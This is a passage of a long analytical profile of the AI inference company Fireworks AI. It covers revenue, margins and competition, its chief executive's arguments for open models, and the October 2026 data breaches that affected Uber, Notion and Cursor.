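| Date | Tokens a day | Annualized revenue | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 25 billion | | FinSMEs |
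| July 2024 | 140 billion | | Bordeaux |
| About March 2025 | | $100 million | Dholakia and colleagues |
| October 2025 | 10 to 15 trillion | $280 million | Fireworks AI; Index Ventures |
| December 2025 | | $305 million | Sacra |
| May 2026 | | $800 million | Sacra |
| July 2026 | 40 to 43 trillion | Over $1 billion | Fireworks AI; Index Ventures |

The revenue figures are broadly consistent, but it is unclear what period the company's claim of fivefold growth covers. Its press release describes the growth as both "year-over-year" and "from its last funding round", which was nine months earlier. The $1 billion figure is about 3.6 times Index's October figure of $280 million. Fivefold growth over a full year would mean that annualized revenue was around $200 million in July 2025, which is plausible.

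At $1 billion in annual revenue and 40 trillion tokens a day, Fireworks takes in an average of roughly 7 cents per million tokens. This is less than a quarter of Kimi K3's lowest public rate, which is 30 cents for re-read text. Most of the traffic must therefore come from much cheaper models, from customers who pay for GPU time, or from large customers with discounts.

Fireworks and Index also disagree about how much of the traffic comes from specialized models, which Fireworks presents as its main business. Fireworks says 95%, while Index says around two-thirds. Neither defines "specialized", and Fireworks may be using a broader definition.

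### A 50% margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which for Fireworks are mainly GPUs and networking. Sacra puts Fireworks' gross margin at about 50%, with a target of 60%, and says subscription software companies typically keep more than 70%. Bordeaux gives the same figures but dates them to July 2025, when Fireworks was far smaller, so they may no longer hold.

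If Fireworks has a gross margin of about 50%, $1 billion of revenue leaves about $500 million to pay for staff, research and sales. The Series D valued the company at 17.5 times its annualized revenue and, at that margin, 35 times its annualized gross profit. Fireworks has only about 200 employees, according to 20VC, so much of the $500 million may be left over, but the company has not published its profit or loss.

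The margin depends on how busy the chips are. Fireworks pays for reserved capacity whether or not customers use it, so if a chip is idle half the time, each token it produces costs twice as much. Better software lowers costs, but competition can force the company to pass the savings on to customers. For example, if Fireworks charges $1.00 for work that costs it 50 cents, cutting the cost to 40 cents at the same price would raise its margin from 50% to its 60% target. If a rival forced the price down to 80 cents, the margin would be 50% with the cost cut and 37.5% without it.

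Fireworks competes with Together AI and Baseten, which sell much the same service. Together also lists Cursor as a customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can add inference to their existing contracts with large businesses, although Microsoft also offers Fireworks through its own platform. Companies such as Groq and Cerebras design chips for fast inference. Free serving software such as vLLM keeps improving, and Sacra warns that this could reduce Fireworks to reselling GPU time. Customers can also switch away more easily because Fireworks uses an OpenAI-style interface, which made it easy to adopt in the first place. Those with fine-tuned models have more reason to stay, since they would have to set up and test each model again elsewhere.

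Investors are also funding competitors such as Baseten. In November 2026 it was preparing to raise $2 billion at a valuation of up to $30 billion, compared with $13 billion in June, according to *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (Dina, 2026). With that much money, a rival can charge low prices for some time.

### Qiao as chief executive

Qiao said in 2024 that she had always focused on the product and had not realised how complicated the rest of running a company would be. In its first two years, Fireworks went through the run on Silicon Valley Bank and once deleted data it should have kept. It had 27 employees at the time of its Series B.

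She has since brought in executives with experience of much larger businesses. George Hu, a former chief operating officer of Salesforce who later worked at Twilio, became president in April 2026. Fireworks also bought Hathora, and Sacra links the purchase to running real-time services across data centres around the world. This would help with products such as voice agents, where a delay of half a second is noticeable.

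On 6 November 2026 Dave Wehner announced that he was leaving Meta to become Fireworks' chief financial officer. He had spent 14 years at Meta, including eight as chief financial officer, and was chief strategy officer when he left. Dina (2026) reported in *Dave Wehner leaves Meta to become CFO of AI start-up Fireworks* that he had known Qiao for a long time and wanted to join a growing company still led by its founder. Qiao said Wehner would expand Fireworks' finance and operations.

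Wehner joined as Fireworks was reportedly preparing to raise money again. On 21 October, Business Insider reported early talks at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, less than two weeks after the company disclosed a security breach. Fireworks declined to comment. In early November, The Information reported that a round would start the following week, with a target valuation of at least $30 billion. Neither Fireworks nor any investor had announced a deal by early December, so $17.5 billion remains its latest confirmed valuation. 20VC said in July that the company expected to reach $2 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year.

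## Her views on open models and safety, and the October 2026 data breaches

Qiao argues that companies should own the AI models their products depend on instead of renting them from a few large laboratories. She has made this case in interviews and, in June 2026, in an article on X. She has a commercial interest in this view, because Fireworks charges companies for adapting and running open models.

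### Owning or renting a model

In 2024 Qiao told Sequoia Capital that developers train large general models on much the same internet text and use similar designs. A company's competitors can rent the same models, so its advantage has to come from its private data and its own idea of a good answer. An insurer may want its summaries to follow a special template, for example, and every online marketplace has its own categories for goods. These rules aren't built into a general model, but Qiao thinks a company can train an open model to follow them with a small set of good examples.

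She doubts that closed laboratories will do this work. She said they each concentrate on a few models. She called OpenAI's goal of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, "a great mission" but a different problem from the ones businesses have. Open models let thousands of researchers and companies work on their own problems. Asked whom she most admired in AI, she named Meta, where she had worked on open-source software, because its free Llama models took power away from the largest cloud and internet companies.

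Companies usually switch because of cost. According to Qiao, customers test an idea with OpenAI's most powerful model and come to Fireworks once they have enough users that delays and bills matter.

A company that builds on an open model "owns" it only in a limited sense. The company can move to another provider if prices rise, and no developer can take the model away, but Fireworks' customers still rent the machines and software that run it. In 2024 Qiao described a future system in which one model would pass each request to the best of several hundred small, specialised ones, and said, "Our ambition is those experts live in Fireworks." Such a system would shift some of its customers' dependence from OpenAI to Fireworks.

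### The 95% claim

Fireworks offers its own traffic as evidence that companies are making this change. Fireworks AI's *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*, from July 2026, says that more than 95% of the company's 40 trillion daily tokens come from models "specialized on customers' proprietary data". That would mean general models produce fewer than 2 trillion tokens a day. Index Ventures gives a lower estimate of two-thirds for the specialized models' share, which would leave about 13 trillion for general models.

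Even if 95% is right, it is a share of tokens, not of customers. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story. If 20 of them each used 1.9 trillion tokens a day on specialized models, they would account for 38 trillion tokens, or 95% of the total, even if the rest had never adapted a model. The figure therefore cannot support Fireworks's conclusion that companies in general "are no longer renting general intelligence".

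The July figure may also be out of date. Fireworks cited Cursor's coding models as a leading example of specialized intelligence, but Cursor moved all its inference elsewhere after the October breaches.

### The case for closed models

Fireworks says that open models "rapidly approach" the best closed ones, which implies that the closed ones are still ahead. A company may reasonably pay for the strongest model available for difficult work, where a mistake costs far more than the tokens.

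Qiao admits that adapting an open model also takes a lot of work. A company has to collect examples, label them, choose among several training methods, test the result and work out why the model still fails in some cases. Sometimes the cause is an unsettled product decision rather than the model. She gave the example of a writing tool that suggests text while the user's cursor is in a table. The tool could finish the cell, add more rows or do nothing, and further training won't help until someone decides which it should do. Fireworks wants to automate all of this work except the product decisions.

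The work pays off only for companies that use a model heavily. Suppose adaptation costs $200,000 in staff time and computing, and the adapted model saves $2 per million tokens. The company breaks even after 100 billion tokens. At a billion tokens a day, that takes 100 days, but at 10 million a day it takes 27 years. If the closed developer cuts its prices or releases a much better model in the meantime, the company may never recover its money.

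Qiao pointed out that some customers skip this work. She said open models were already very good at coding, transcription, translation and reading text in images without fine-tuning. Those customers can save money at once, but their competitors can download the same model, so the argument from private data does not apply to them. They also still have to run the model well enough for a live product, which is the problem Bordeaux described. The developer of a closed model does that work for its customers, as Fireworks does for users of open models.

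### A prediction about models of equal size

In the same 2024 interview, Qiao predicted that open and closed models of the same size would converge in quality. She was referring to models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, "or even within 100-billion", and suggested revisiting the prediction in a couple of years. If it proved correct, she said, companies would compete on how well they customised their models.

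That time has now passed, but the outcome is still unclear. A fair test would compare open and closed models of the same size, and developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts. Size has also become harder to define, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 400 billion parameters might use 20 billion at a time, which would put it far above Qiao's limit by total parameters but well within it by parameters used per token.

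Results from the largest open models do not settle whether Qiao's prediction is correct. Kimi K3, on which Fireworks built Ember-1, has far more than 100 billion parameters. If it matches a closed model on some task, that benefits Fireworks' customers, but it could be because Kimi K3 is larger. Fireworks' July 2026 claim also differed from Qiao's prediction because the claim compared open models with the best closed ones regardless of size.

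Qiao said engineers at Meta had once assumed that the design of recommendation models was settled, but new designs brought large improvements a few years later. She expected the same to happen with generative AI. If a closed laboratory found the next such design and kept it secret, the gap between open and closed models could reopen at every model size.

### Statements on safety

Qiao's comments on safety mostly concern the content that models produce. In a 2024 interview she worried about misleading or inappropriate answers, and said that use of Llama Guard was lagging. Llama Guard is a free model from Meta that checks users' requests and a model's answers for harmful material. Filtering is a particular problem for open models because whoever runs one decides whether to use a filter, whereas the developer of a closed model can check every request that passes through its service.

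It is not clear what she thinks about catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, or about regulation. Neither subject came up in the Sequoia interview or in Fireworks' funding announcement.

Policy on Chinese models affects her company directly. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The six included Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. Fireworks released Ember-1 about two weeks after the accusation. Qiao does not appear to have commented publicly on the accusation or on the wider debate about Chinese open models.

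### Two intrusions in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the company's successive accounts of the breach. Fireworks first said the intruder had reached settings for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These settings included API keys, which work like passwords and let a program use another company's service. At that stage Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

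The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and had a security incident on 23 October. The next day an intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines, ran an unauthorised program there and gained access to more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

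Fireworks published a fuller account on 9 November, saying its investigators had found that the first intrusion also affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets such as API keys, datasets and incomplete models. Customers relying on the first announcement would have underestimated the damage for about a month. Fireworks added that it does not store payment card numbers and had found no effect on its inference, Training SDK or Nexus products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026).

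The company linked the first intrusion to a criminal group that makes money from "LLMjacking", or selling stolen access to language models. The victim is billed for the buyers' use. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) quotes Google researchers who had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in other cases. Nobody outside the investigation has confirmed the link, and Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

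Fireworks notified law enforcement and hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It also replaced credentials, reduced privileges, restricted access to data and increased monitoring. Claims Journal quotes a company spokesperson and a written statement, but nothing from Qiao, who does not appear to have spoken publicly about the breaches.

### Uber, Notion and Cursor

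The intruder took Uber's data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut its data connections. The intruder had used Fireworks' credentials to read a cloud storage area that Uber had built for Fireworks. It held images of driving licences, along with the names, addresses, birth dates and licence numbers extracted from them. Uber's alerts did not go off because the credentials were valid and the transfers were of a kind that Fireworks allowed.

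Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, counts a total of 7,870 people across Uber's filings in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island. Uber also notified drivers in California and Illinois without saying how many, so the total is probably higher. Uber had found no misuse of the data by 10 November. It has not explained why an AI company needed access to driving licences. The extracted text suggests models were reading the images, one of the tasks Qiao had said open models did well.

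Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, learned the extent of the breach in stages, according to its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks reported that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning, and a day later it deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached real customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data they had accessed.

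That data included conversations with Notion's AI assistant from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion had used Fireworks to sort the conversations for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Most had no label identifying the writer or workspace, but people may have pasted passwords or other sensitive information into them. On 17 November, Gonzales (2026) reported in *Notion Breach Fallout* that Notion had since found exposed API keys for other companies' services.

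Fireworks had promised by contract to retain no data, according to a Notion help page cited in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026). During its investigation, Notion learned that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". If Notion's account is accurate, Fireworks broke a promise that customers have little means of checking themselves.

The damage spread furthest at Cursor. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. Cursor was allowed to use these records for training, and they came from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on privacy mode. A small number contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. Starting with those, the attacker got into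 some of Cursor's internal tools and reached archived source code and customer support emails.

On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to place a malicious copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's extension marketplace. It was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor said Fireworks had exposed the key, but accepted part of the blame because the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate".

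All three companies trace their incidents to Fireworks, but David notes that none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

### The class action

On 17 November a former Uber driver from Illinois sued Fireworks, but not Uber, in federal court in Northern California. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026), he says he uploaded his licence to prove his identity when he joined Uber. He alleges that Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to the storage area and failed to protect such sensitive data properly.

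The driver accuses Fireworks of negligence and unjust enrichment, and of breaking an Illinois law on the use of information from driving licences. That law provides for at least $250 per violation, so Fireworks would owe at least $2.5 million, plus legal fees, if 10,000 Illinois drivers had one valid claim each. He also wants the court to order Fireworks to improve its security and pay for credit monitoring.

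He hopes to represent everyone in the United States whose licence data the intruder accessed, and estimates there are "thousands if not hundreds of thousands" of them. The court would first have to approve the case as a class action. Responsibility for the storage area is likely to be disputed, since Uber built it and Fireworks held the credentials the intruder used.

### Who holds the data

The breaches expose a weakness in Qiao's argument. She tells companies to build on their private data, but they have to give Fireworks access to that data to do so on its platform. Cursor shared its coding records with Fireworks, apparently for training, and the attacker then copied them. A company that only sends requests should have less to lose, because the vendor can discard each one after answering it. Notion's contract required this, but its customers' conversations were still exposed, and owning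 the model would not have protected either Notion or Cursor.

The breaches also support part of her case. Notion disconnected from Fireworks overnight, and Cursor moved all its inference elsewhere. Because several companies can run the same open model, a customer can leave one provider without changing models, which is impossible when a closed model has only one provider. But neither company has said how much work the move took, and Notion had to switch off the feature that used the exposed conversations. Leaving also did not recover the data that the intruders had already copied.

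Closed models also carry vendor risks. In November 2025, a breach occurred at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. OpenAI notified the affected users and removed Mixpanel from its products. That breach did not expose account credentials or tokens, so it was less serious in that respect than the ones at Fireworks, but two cases are too few to show which kind of service is safer.

A company can keep its data away from AI vendors by running an open model on its own machines, which is rarely possible with a closed one. It then has to maintain and secure the system itself, and a small company may do that less well than a specialist. For companies that stay with a vendor, David recommends sending as little data as possible, limiting what each key can access and where it works, and practising how to cut the vendor off quickly. Cursor has since restricted where many of its credentials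 can be used.
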